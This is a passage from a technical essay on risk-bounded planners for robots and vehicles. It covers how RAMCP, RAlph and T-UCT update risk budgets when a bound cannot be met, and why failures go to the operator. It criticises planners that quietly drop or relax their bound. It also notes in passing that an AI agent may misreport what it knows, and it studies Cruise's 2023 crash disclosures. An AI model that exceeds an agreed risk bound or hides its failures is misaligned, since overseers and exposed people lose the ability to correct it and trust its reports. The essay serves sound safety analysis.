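In the example, this is (0.6 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.2. RAlph's printed pseudocode divides by the actual outcome's estimated risk instead of its probability. This contradicts the example and would divide by zero whenever the agent reached a state with zero estimated risk, so programmers should follow the example.

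A budget can also rise. Under the looser bound of 10%, the delivery robot could toss a coin to choose between two plans: creeping and parking, which has a risk of 8%, and taking the direct road, which has a risk of 12%. If the coin selects creeping, the budget becomes 0.08, because the direct road accounts for the rest. The budget is then (0.08 − 0.2 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0 in G and (0.08 − 0.8 × 0) / 0.2 = 0.4 in B. The 40% budget in B is correct because the plan included that risk before the robot moved.

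A planner that ignores the other outcomes can break a bound it could have met. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC-POMCP, a tree search planner that limits expected cost. After an action chosen without randomising, CC-POMCP adjusts the limit for the immediate cost and for discounting, but not for which outcome occurred. Kurečka and colleagues give a counterexample with a limit of 0.5, in which the first action leads to one of two equally likely states. In one state the agent always incurs a cost of 1, which uses up the whole limit (0.5 × 1), so it should accept no cost in the other. CC-POMCP still has a limit of 0.5 in that other state and incurs an expected cost of 0.5 there, so the total expected cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

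Designers could avoid these calculations by giving every step a fixed risk allowance, but the allowance would have to be very small. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) derives a formula that allows each step 0.05% when a mission of 100 steps has a 5% bound. This would rule out many good plans that take most of their risk in one place, such as at a busy road crossing.

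Most planning algorithms rely on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the only optimal policy for a constrained problem can violate this principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2012), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, recovered a form of it by letting the constraint change at states the plan reaches later. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) shows that a probability constraint causes the same problem, and that adding the right information to the state removes it. In *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022), this information includes the current level of the constraint. A planner should therefore treat its remaining risk budget as part of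 its state, like its position or battery charge.

### Three rules for the next step

The general formula assumes that the old budget was achievable. Published planners deal with an unachievable one in three different ways.

RAMCP sets the budget to zero, whatever the outcome. Chatterjee and colleagues chose this so that the planner would behave "conservatively" and keep minimising risk.

RAlph relaxes the bound first. It chooses its action by solving a linear program that maximises payoff within the budget. If the program has no solution, RAlph resets the bound to the lowest risk achievable in its search tree and solves again. For the delivery robot, this raises the bound from 0.05 to 0.08, and the general formula then gives budgets of 0 in G and 0.4 in B.

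T-UCT, the planner in *Threshold UCT*, keeps the original bound and carries the shortfall forward. It limits expected cost, which equals risk if failure costs 1 and ends the run. Let Δ be the old budget, c_min the lowest achievable cost after the chosen action, c_t the lowest achievable cost from the actual outcome t, and p the probability of t. Without discounting or immediate costs, the new budget is

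Δ′ = c_t − (c_min − Δ) / p.

The delivery robot's shortfall is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. Its budget is 0 − 0.03 / 0.8 = −0.0375 in G and 0.4 − 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.25 in B.

At the next step, each planner tests whether the lowest achievable risk is within its new budget:

| Rule | In G, where the lowest risk is 0 | In B, where the lowest risk is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| RAMCP | Budget 0, test passes | Budget 0, test fails |
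| RAlph | Budget 0, test passes | Budget 0.4, test passes |
| T-UCT | Budget −0.0375, test fails | Budget 0.25, test fails |

All three rules lead to the same actions. In G, the robot parks because continuing the delivery carries a 4% risk and the budget is zero or less. In B, it takes the least risky action.

T-UCT's negative budget comes from applying the general formula to the original bound, which gives (0.05 − 0.08) / 0.8. It means that even perfect safety in G could not have brought the plan's risk down to 5%. Similarly, 0.25 is the highest risk in B at which the plan would have met the bound. RAlph and T-UCT do the same arithmetic, but RAlph starts from 0.08 and T-UCT from 0.05.

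Kurečka and colleagues prove that after an infeasible budget, the next budget is also infeasible under the estimates the planner had when it acted. T-UCT therefore keeps minimising cost, as RAMCP does. The rule is stricter than necessary because it assigns the whole shortfall to every outcome. The delivery robot's two budgets average 0.8 × (−0.0375) + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02, below the original 0.05.

The rules lead to different actions when a later search changes the estimates. Suppose the robot is in B and the planner finds one way out with a risk of 0.3 and no payoff, and another with a risk of 0.4 and a payoff of 5. RAlph has a budget of 0.4 and takes the second for its payoff, while RAMCP and T-UCT take the first. This is a serious weakness in RAlph's rule. The operator never agreed to a bound of 8%, so the planner should not use the extra risk to earn payoff when it finds a safer option.

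Now suppose the search finds a way out of B with a risk of 0.2. This is within T-UCT's budget of 0.25, so T-UCT starts seeking payoff again, while RAMCP goes on minimising risk. T-UCT has good reason to switch back, because if the lowest risk in B is 0.2, the minimum risk at the start was only 4% and the 5% bound could be met all along.

RAMCP's rule is still the easiest to defend as a default, because it does not depend on estimates for outcomes that did not occur. It also does not force the robot to abandon its task. With a budget of zero, the robot in G could still hand over the parcel at the kerb if that added no risk.

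### Keeping a separate record

RAMCP detects that it cannot guarantee its bound by comparing U, its upper estimate of the minimum achievable risk, with the budget. This works at the first step, when the budget is still the operator's bound. After a fallback, the budget is zero. In G, U is also zero, so the test passes.

Suppose each planner sends a warning whenever its test fails. RAMCP would stop warning once it reached G, even though it had just taken a risk of at least 8% when the bound was 5%. RAlph would send no warning in B, where the robot faces a 40% risk. T-UCT would keep sending warnings after the robot had parked safely.

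A better test on the working budget would not solve this, because the budget does not record whether the robot exceeded its bound. After the fallback, RAlph's budgets are 0 in G and 0.4 in B. A robot with a 10% bound that crept forward after its coin toss has the same two budgets, but it kept within its bound and RAlph did not.

The difference is not visible in the robot's behaviour either. *When Does Risk-Controlled Throughput Forecasting Actually Control Risk?* (2026), for example, tested a method for satellite links that selects capacity forecasts to keep the rate of overestimates within a requested budget. When the method could not meet the budget, it returned its most cautious forecast, however low the budget was. On all four datasets, the rate of overestimates was the same for every budget at or below 15%. The original evaluation used a budget of 35%, at which the problem never appeared.

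A planner should therefore store four things separately:

- the agreed bound, 0.05, which the planner must not change;
- a lasting record of the failure, including the lowest risk it could find at the time, 0.08;
- the working budget, which may be zero;
- the lowest risk it can find from the present state, 0 in G or 0.4 in B.

The record should persist after the robot reaches safety, while the last figure should change with the robot's situation.

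At least one planning algorithm already records its guarantee separately from its budget. ARCS, from *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023), stores the number of steps for which it can guarantee that its policy satisfies the constraint. If it finds no feasible action at some point in its plan, it uses the action with the lowest expected cost and sets this number to zero, which means the guarantee no longer holds, whatever the budget is.

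### Whether past risk still counts

Suppose the planner restores the 5% bound when the robot reaches G. Continuing the delivery has a 4% risk, which the bound allows, but the whole policy then has a risk of 11.2%.

In 1,000 deliveries, about 200 robots would land in B and 80 of them would have accidents. The other 800 would have no accidents if they parked and about 32 if they carried on, which would bring the total to 112, when the operator had agreed to 50. Restoring the bound repeats CC-POMCP's mistake, since it gives the robot in G an allowance that the risk in B has already used up.

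There is also a reasonable case for letting the robot in G continue. It did not land in B, so the 40% risk there no longer applies to this trip. A second robot that started its delivery in G, with its own 5% bound, would be allowed to continue. Both robots have the same options and pose the same danger to the people around them, so stopping only the first seems arbitrary.

Ho and colleagues base their model on a similar requirement. At every point in a run, the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the limit. Costs that might have occurred on other branches do not count, so a robot that has reached G without incurring any cost still has its full 5%.

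Ho and colleagues argue for it with an example of a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher reward but a 50% chance of rocks, which would do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks, and the limit on expected damage is 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it detects rocks in A, the expected damage from entering is 0.8 × 10 = 8. An ordinary constrained plan can still send the rover in, because the expected damage is only 2 when the sensor detects no rocks, and the average of the two is 5, which meets the limit. The rover then chooses a tunnel where the expected damage is over the limit although a safe one is available, which they call "stochastic self-destruction".

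In a larger simulated version, a conventional planner entered tunnel A in 51% of runs even when the rover observed rocks there. ARCS never did, but its average reward was lower (1.03 against 1.61). Replanning at each step with an updated budget reduced the conventional planner's violation rate only from 50% to 31%.

The tunnel example is a strong argument against taking extra risk for payoff after bad news. By that argument, a planner with a budget of 0.4 in B should still choose the safest way out. But the example does not justify restoring the bound in G after a fallback. In the model of Ho and colleagues, a good branch may use the full limit because every bad branch must also stay within it, which keeps the average within it too. The delivery robot cannot stay within 5% in B, so it does not meet the condition that makes using the full 5% in G safe.

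Wang and Gros relax the budget in a way that makes the loss of safety explicit. They note that meeting the bound at the start does not limit the remaining risk in a particular run, because the remaining chance of safety stays the same only on average. When their controller replans, the new plan must be at least γ times as safe as the rest of the old plan from the current state, where γ is at most 1. The rest of the old plan always meets this condition, so the controller has an acceptable plan whenever it replans.

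For the delivery robot, the old plan was to park in G, which was 100% safe. With γ = 1, the new plan must also be 100% safe. Carrying on is 96% safe, so the operator would have to set γ to 0.96 or lower to allow it. The plan was 92% safe at the start, so with γ = 0.96 the method guarantees that the whole trip is at least 0.96 × 0.92, or about 88.3%, safe. The trip's actual safety is 88.8%. Wang and Gros assume that the first plan meets the safety bound, but the same multiplication works for a first plan that is 92% safe.

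Which view is right depends on what the operator agreed to. If the 5% applies to a whole delivery, past risk counts and the robot should stay in G. If the operator wants a separate 5% for each stage, that limit is legitimate but weaker, and the operator should choose it before the trip. The planner should not switch to the weaker limit because the first has become inconvenient.

### When the constraint disappears

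When U is still 1 after a search, RAMCP drops the constraint and sets the next budget to 1, so it does not always become conservative when it cannot meet the bound.

RAMCP applies its constraint only if both U and the budget are below 1. Once the budget is 1, the second condition fails, so the planner sets the budget to 1 again at every later step. A single unsuccessful search therefore removes the constraint for the rest of the run, even if the next search finds a perfectly safe route.

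The conservative setting does not protect against this. Suppose the delivery robot has fallen back and has a budget of zero, but the next search lasts only a tenth of a second and finds no successful history. U is then 1, so the planner maximises payoff from then on. When U is 1, an implementation should therefore leave the budget unchanged as well as switch to a prepared fallback.

Tests of RAMCP suggest that short searches are a problem. Brázdil and colleagues adapted it to problems with failure states and compared it with RAlph over 1,000 runs of each task. In one maze with a bound of zero, RAMCP failed in 65% of runs and RAlph in none. In a gambling task with a bound of 5%, RAMCP failed in 23.4% of runs and RAlph in 3.5%. Brázdil and colleagues attribute the maze result to RAMCP's slow search. They do not report how often RAMCP dropped its constraint, so it is unclear how many of the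 failures resulted from doing so.

The budget can also grow through an unsound update. In a sound update, the immediate cost plus the new budget, averaged over the possible outcomes, should not exceed the old budget. Kurečka and colleagues found that RAMCP sometimes violates this rule, so its budget can increase until the constraint in effect no longer limits the planner.

They saw this often in a simulated drive through Manhattan, where traffic made journey times uncertain. The agent could accept maintenance jobs, earning 1 for each job it reached and incurring a cost of 0.1 if it was late. Kurečka and colleagues tested 600 combinations of settings, including cost limits from 0 to 0.6, with 300 runs of each. With a time limit of half a second per decision, the results were:

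| Planner | Settings with average cost within the limit | Settings that passed a looser statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| T-UCT | 75% | 100% |
| CC-POMCP | 94% | 100% |
| RAMCP | 25% | 45% |

The looser test is whether the data rule out a true expected cost more than 0.05 above the limit. CC-POMCP looks safest because it refused almost every job, and its payoff was as little as a tenth of T-UCT's. Its flawed update did little harm in a task where it hardly used its budget.

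The three planners met a limit of zero about equally often, but RAMCP fell behind as the limit rose. A zero budget is easier to manage because it doesn't have to be divided among outcomes, which somewhat supports using zero after a fallback. But the experiments do not directly compare the three fallback rules. They measure whether a planner met the limit, so if the limit was impossible to meet, a planner that minimized the cost scored no better than one that ignored it.

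A badly designed update can also shrink the budget for no good reason. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) limits the average cost in the worst few per cent of outcomes. Its update subtracts the current estimate of this cost from the budget at a point in the search tree. Read literally, it does this each time the search returns to that point, so a hundred simulations would reduce the budget a hundred times before the robot had moved. The budget for the next step should depend on what the robot has done and what happened, not on how long the planner has been searching.

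RAlph also has an exception, which applies only when it has to relax the bound during training. It then explores more, on the assumption that its risk estimates are too pessimistic. It ignores the linear program and selects actions with probabilities proportional to their search scores, which combine estimated payoff with a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried and do not include risk.

For the delivery robot, the best payoffs after creeping, taking the direct road and stopping are 8, 20 and 0. RAlph rescales these to 0.4, 1 and 0. Without the bonus, it would take the direct road with probability 1 / 1.4, or about 71%. Choosing actions this way is a sensible way to test the estimates in a simulator, but on a robot that continues learning in traffic, it would produce the riskiest behaviour just when the planner has found no way to meet the bound. Developers must therefore switch off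 this random choice before the robot leaves the simulator.

### Lifting the conservative setting

Reaching a safe state does not by itself justify lifting the conservative setting. The planner already counted G as one of the two possible outcomes when it calculated a minimum risk of 8%, so reaching G is good luck and does not show that the calculation was wrong.

However, the planner can lift the setting itself if new evidence shows that its original risk calculation was wrong. Suppose that after the robot reaches G, further searching shows that the lowest risk in B was 0.2 all along. The minimum risk at the start was then 0.04, and the fallback was a false alarm. The planner can calculate the budget it would have had, (0.05 − 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.0125. With this budget, the robot still could not carry on every time at a risk of 4%, but it could do so with a probability of about 31%. To make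 this correction, the planner must keep the parts of the search tree that cover outcomes that did not occur. RAMCP deletes them after every action.

In other cases, the planner should leave the decision to the operator who set the bound or, if the bound comes from a safety rule, to whoever has to approve it. The operator may have a good reason to let the robot continue, such as an urgent parcel, but should know that continuing raises the risk of the whole policy from 8% to 11.2%.

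Waiting for an answer usually does little harm, because the question arises mainly when the robot is already safe. In B, restoring the 5% bound would change nothing, since every available action exceeds it. In G, the robot can stay parked. If waiting is dangerous, or the robot often loses contact, the operator can give permission in advance. For example, the operator could allow a parked robot to finish its delivery at most once a day, if the remaining risk is below 5%. The operator would then have to include these trips when calculating the fleet's overall risk.

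A new delivery can start with a new budget, because the operator has agreed to a bound for each trip, but the record of the earlier failure should remain. If the planner falls back because its model has become wrong, as when the cyclist in Brüdigam and colleagues' example starts to move less predictably, someone should also correct the model before the next trip, or the new budget will be based on the same error.

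The planner also needs to avoid flickering, or switching rapidly between normal operation and fallback. Suppose it estimates the minimum risk on successive steps as 5.2%, 4.9%, 5.1%, 4.8% and 5.3%. If it falls back above 5% and resumes normal operation below 5%, it will switch at every step. The robot might repeatedly start to cross a road and then pull back.

Control engineers have two standard remedies, and they use both in the Simplex architecture. A Simplex system pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified with a simpler controller that takes over near the limits of safety. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, designed such a system for a parcel robot that must stay within a metre of its path on a two-metre pavement. The high-performance controller regains control only if its next action would keep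 the robot in the safe region and a minimum time has passed since the simpler controller took over. The delay limits rapid switching, which can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

The other remedy is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for leaving the fallback than for entering it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the system calculates a number that grows with the square of the distance from a stable point. The high-performance controller regains control only when this number is below a set fraction of its value at the edge of the safe region. With a fraction of 0.25, the system must be less than halfway from the stable point to the edge.

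A planner with a 5% bound could combine the two by falling back as soon as the estimate exceeds 5% and resuming only after it has stayed below 4% for ten seconds. The delay should apply only to resuming, because a delay before the fallback would use up braking distance, as Uber's one-second suppression did in Tempe.

Developers should look for flickering in individual runs, because averages can hide it. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) describes a navigation method that continually adjusts the weight it gives to risk. As the budget for contact in a picking zone fell from 30% to 2%, the average contact rate fell from 26.8% to 1.1%. At budgets in between, single runs could still exceed the limit, because the method oscillates around the point where it only just satisfies the constraint.

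Hysteresis and delays prevent flickering, but they cannot replace the operator's permission. A robot parked in G has zero risk, so it would meet the 4% threshold immediately and the ten-second delay soon afterwards. If the planner then restored the 5% bound automatically, the robot would continue its delivery, and the policy's total risk would still be 11.2%.

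## Why the failure should be reported

A planner can choose the right fallback and risk budget and still leave people wrongly believing that it is working normally. When the delivery robot cannot meet its 5% bound, it creeps forward at a risk of 8%. It still parks without incident on most trips, so to anyone watching it just looks cautious.

By choosing a 5% risk bound, the operator made a commitment that other people relied on, including the insurer, the city that allowed the robots onto its streets, and pedestrians who have never heard of the figure. After the fallback, that commitment no longer holds. Over 1,000 trips that start in the delivery robot's position, the bound allows at most 50 accidents on average, but there will be about 80.

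Only the planner has the figures that reveal the failure in time. Without them, people have to count accidents, which is slow. A hundred trips at an 8% accident risk produce eight accidents on average, but a fleet that keeps to 5% has eight or more in about 13% of such batches. If one trip in ten runs at 8% and the rest at 5%, the overall rate is 5.3%, which is very hard to tell from 5%.

Chatterjee and colleagues used these figures in their own experiments. They lowered the bound step by step until RAMCP no longer found a feasible solution. They also plotted the share of runs that failed against a "stated risk", the larger of the bound and the planner's upper estimate U after the first search. If a planner falls back silently, its operator sees neither the infeasibility nor the stated risk.

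People could act on a report of the failure because they have options the robot lacks. A remote driver could take over, a colleague on the street could hold back traffic, and a dispatcher could keep other robots away from the same road.

### What a report is worth

Suppose an accident costs 500, and the operator can spend 10 to send help that cuts the delivery robot's risk of an accident from 0.08 to 0.02. Without help, the expected cost is 0.08 × 500 = 40. With help, it is 10 + 0.02 × 500 = 20. A true report is therefore worth 40 − 20 = 20.

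Some reports will be false because the search ran out of time before it found a policy within the bound. Suppose that help does nothing on those trips, so that each false report wastes 10. If a share p of reports is true, responding to all of them gains

20p − 10(1 − p) per report,

which is positive when p is more than a third. In general, p must exceed the cost of help divided by the expected harm that help prevents, here 10 / (0.06 × 500). If an accident cost 5,000, it would be enough for one report in thirty to be true. If help only cut the risk to 0.06, it would prevent 10 of expected harm at a cost of 10, and responding would never show a profit. The one-third figure is slightly too strict, since help probably does some good even on a trip that was within its bound.

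A report can be valuable even when the plan still meets its safety bound. Under the looser bound of 10%, a robot that lands in the bad state B faces a 40% risk that its plan already accounted for. If help could cut that risk to 10%, a report would be worth 0.3 × 500 − 10 = 140. A planner should therefore report sharp rises in risk as well as broken bounds, and distinguish between the two.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision, which is a general reason to want such reports. Without the information, a person must choose one action for all cases, and the best choice is the action with the highest average value. With it, the person can choose the best action in each case. The average value cannot be lower, because the person can still choose the same action every time. If the same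 action is best in every case, the information does not raise the expected value.

For example, suppose one trip in twenty breaks its bound. Sending help on every trip loses 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 per trip on average, so an operator without reports should never send help. With accurate reports, the operator sends help only on the trips that break their bound, and gains 0.05 × 20 = 1 per trip on average.

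Good's result is also a reason to prefer detailed reports to bare ones. Suppose a planner sends 100 reports. For 20 of them, it has shown that the bound is impossible to meet, and all 20 are true. For the other 80, it ran out of time, and only 10 are true. Overall, 30% of the reports are true. If they all look alike, responding to every one loses 100 in total. If the planner includes its reason in each report, the operator can respond to only the 20 certain ones and gain 400.

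The proof of Good's theorem assumes that receiving information takes no effort and that the person uses it well, and neither is generally true of alarms. If reading a report takes attention worth 2, the share of reports that must be true to break even rises from a third to 40%. People can also react badly to a true report. Suppose a quarter of operators respond by seizing the controls, which raises the robot's risk from 8% to 12%, a loss of 20. A true report is then worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 = 10 on average, and half of all reports must be true for reporting to break even. The theorem is a reason to make information available, but it does not justify interrupting someone with all of it.

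### Objections to reporting

The robot should report the failure even if it has taken its least risky action, because other people may be able to reduce the risk further. In the example, the lowest risk among the robot's own three actions is 8%, but with help from the remote driver and the colleague in the street, the risk is 2%. The operator also has to decide whether the robot may continue its delivery once it reaches the good state G, and cannot decide this without knowing that the robot broke its bound. A report would add nothing if nobody could help the robot and nobody would repeat the mission.

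A report can also come too late. In Tempe, Uber's car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too little time for any human to respond. In an emergency like that, the vehicle has to act without human help, and designers should not count on a report to reduce the risk. However, a planner often finds, before the vehicle has moved, that it cannot meet a bound, and a human would have hours to respond to a report from Lamarre and colleagues' lunar rover.

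A late report can still protect other people. If it leads the operator to move 50 robots from a road where each would have had an 8% risk of an accident to routes where each has at most a 5% risk, it prevents at least 1.5 accidents on average.

The objection that alarms cause distrust is harder to answer. At the break-even point, two out of three reports are false, and a real operator might stop responding long before that. The one-third figure is therefore a minimum, and a planner that sends many false alarms needs better estimates or a less intrusive way to report doubtful failures. But people may lose trust more completely if they discover that someone hid a failure from them, as happened with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary.

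### What the Cruise car did

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the car's behaviour, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, after redacting parts of Exponent's. The car is not known to have used a numerical risk bound, but its fallback of pulling over made things worse, and Cruise did not explain it.

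At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver hit the pedestrian, who was crossing against the signal, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Exponent reconstructed what followed:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's contact with her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her while the Cruise car is in the next lane at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
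| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Exponent wrote only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". It calculated that the car could have prevented contact by braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand. A planner could therefore have started braking up to about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her and still avoided her, if it had predicted that she might end up in its lane. Exponent lists the lack of any such prediction as a contributing factor, though it also thinks that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

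The dragging is easier to judge. The car could make an emergency stop or pull over, and it wrongly pulled over because it misjudged where she was. Just before contact, the laser sensors used to locate the impact detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a pullover. A map error also kept the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stopped. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

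A report from the planner could not have stopped the car from dragging her. The pullover took seven seconds, and according to notes from an internal review, one remote assistant saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

The planner's own account would also have been wrong. Its sensors briefly detected her legs under the car, but it never classified or tracked them, and it finally stopped because of the wheel speeds. As far as the software could tell, it had been in a side collision and was carrying out the correct response. A planner can report only the risks it has estimated, so a useful report also needs evidence that does not depend on the planner's conclusions. Here that evidence existed, since a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. (An AI agent may also misreport what it does know, which is a separate problem.)

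### What Cruise told people

Cruise's staff soon understood what the car had done. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues in the company's chat channel that the car seemed to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees attended a meeting at 6 a.m. that discussed it, and by 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video that showed it. Quinn Emanuel then traced what outsiders learned:

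| Audience | What Cruise's staff did on 3 October | How the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Played a video that kept cutting out, and did not mention the dragging | From the full video, which Cruise sent that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Played a video, though the two sides dispute which one, and did not mention the dragging | From another agency |
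| CPUC | Described the crash by telephone without the pullover or the dragging | From the full video, which Cruise sent on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Played the full video without technical problems | From watching it and asking questions |
| Reporters | Showed a video that ended at the impact, and said that the car had stopped immediately | From a local politician, whom *Forbes* quoted on 6 October |

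The car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting. The staff nevertheless planned to play the video and wait for questions. This worked once, with the city officials, who watched it as many as half a dozen times. At the other meetings, viewers could miss the second movement because the internet connection was unreliable and they did not know what to look for. Some employees remembered telling the DMV that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition". Quinn Emanuel points out that no one would have learned from this term that a person was trapped underneath.

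NHTSA's rules required written reports to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's first report, due within a day, also left out the pullover and the dragging. In the second, due after ten days, Cruise stated that there were no updates. A paralegal prepared both, and no lawyer appears to have reviewed the second. Cruise disclosed the movement in its third report, on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

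Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, but it had not interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions.

Ten months later, Cruise agreed to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* quotes a statement from prosecutors that Cruise "admits and accepts responsibility for the charge". As evidence about the written report, that admission outweighs the law firm's earlier finding.

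The technical failure and the disclosure failure had different causes and needed different remedies. Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car stationary, which better reporting could not have done. But the update could not fix a reporting process that left crash reports to a paralegal. That process would have been just as weak if the car had made an emergency stop and there had been no dragging to disclose.

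The disclosure failure mattered for safety mainly because other cars had the same fault. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but the chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Cruise did not send the DMV the full video until 13 October, or explain the car's second movement until 16 October. Until then, the DMV let the cars continue without a full account from the company. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles.

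Prompt disclosure might not have taken the cars off the road at once. The DMV took eight days to suspend the permits after hearing Cruise's explanation, and NHTSA had the full video on the first afternoon but did not open an investigation until 16 October.

### Whether honesty is legally riskier

Companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet, since a report can prompt an investigation or help an injured person to sue. For Cruise, however, the fines came from its reporting:

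| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | $500,000 | A false record in a federal investigation |
| CPUC | $112,500 | Allegations that Cruise had covered up the incident |

The first figure comes from *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) and the third from Transport Topics. Cruise had initially offered the CPUC $75,000. The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors delay prosecution as long as the company keeps to its terms. The agreement runs for three years, Claims Journal (2024) reported, and requires annual reports to prosecutors. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials gave Cruise credit for investigating promptly and offering to cooperate.

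The permit suspension is less clear evidence for reporting failures honestly. One of the DMV's two grounds was that the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. That ground would have applied even if Cruise had explained everything on the first morning. It is also hard to generalise from a company that was caught, because successfully concealed failures do not appear in any public record, so nobody can compare the consequences of concealing a failure with those of reporting it.

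The objection is therefore somewhat plausible as a prediction of what companies will do, but it is a poor reason to build a planner that doesn't report its failures. The people exposed to the risk did not agree to accept more of it to protect the operator in court. If anything, the temptation to keep quiet is a reason to make the report automatic, because a planner can record that it has broken its bound before anyone knows whether an accident will follow, and so before anyone has a motive to leave it out.

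Authorities can also make reporting less risky for those who report. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That statement concerns general-purpose AI models, not vehicles, and it does not prevent someone from suing over the facts in a report.

### Duties to report in late 2026

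US and EU law mostly requires reports about harm. In the United States, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA issued a third amended version on 24 April 2025, which replaced the second on 16 June 2025. The deadlines Cruise faced came from the version in force in 2023.

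The order requires a report only after a crash, so it does not work as a rule for reporting infeasibility. If a robotaxi company had 1,000 fallbacks, each with an 8% risk of a crash, about 80 would end in a crash that the company might have to report. In the other 920 or so, the cars would have exceeded the same risk bound, but the order would not require a report.

State rules can also leave gaps. California's DMV has a collision form with space for a narrative, but Cruise concluded that it applied only to cars with a testing permit. The car in the crash had a deployment permit, so Cruise did not file the form.

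*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities that supervise the market. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper adds that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template before the duty began, and gives early detection of risks as one of its aims. However, a planner that breaks its bound but causes none of the listed outcomes has not caused a serious incident under this definition.

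Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. It postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for others to 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so its start date of 2 August 2026 appears unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty therefore seems to have formally begun but to apply to few systems until those rules take effect. In any case, the Act leaves most requirements for self-driving cars to the EU's separate laws on vehicle approval.

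UN Regulation No. 185 comes closer to requiring reports of failed fallbacks. Under the draft, a vehicle's failure to reach its "mitigated" risk condition must be reported even if no one is hurt. That duty alone would not have covered the Cruise pullover, because the car did stop. It would also not cover the delivery robot, which breaks its bound and then parks as planned.

Cruise itself proposed a broader reporting trigger in January 2024, when it offered, as part of a settlement with the CPUC, to give the regulator more data about minimal risk conditions as well as collisions. Such a rule would alert a regulator to fallbacks even when nobody was hurt, but it would still not require the company to disclose the risk its planner had calculated.

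## Telling the operator what failed and what can be done

An operator who receives an infeasibility report usually has to decide what to do, sometimes within seconds, so the report should contain little beyond the facts needed for that decision.

### What the report should contain

Six items cover most cases:

- the agreed bound and the failure it refers to, since "5%" means little to a dispatcher who does not know whether it counts scrapes or only injuries
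- the risk now expected, with its uncertainty (if the search has only narrowed the minimum risk to between 6% and 10%, the report should give both figures)
- whether the bound is impossible to meet, or the planner has merely not found a way to meet it
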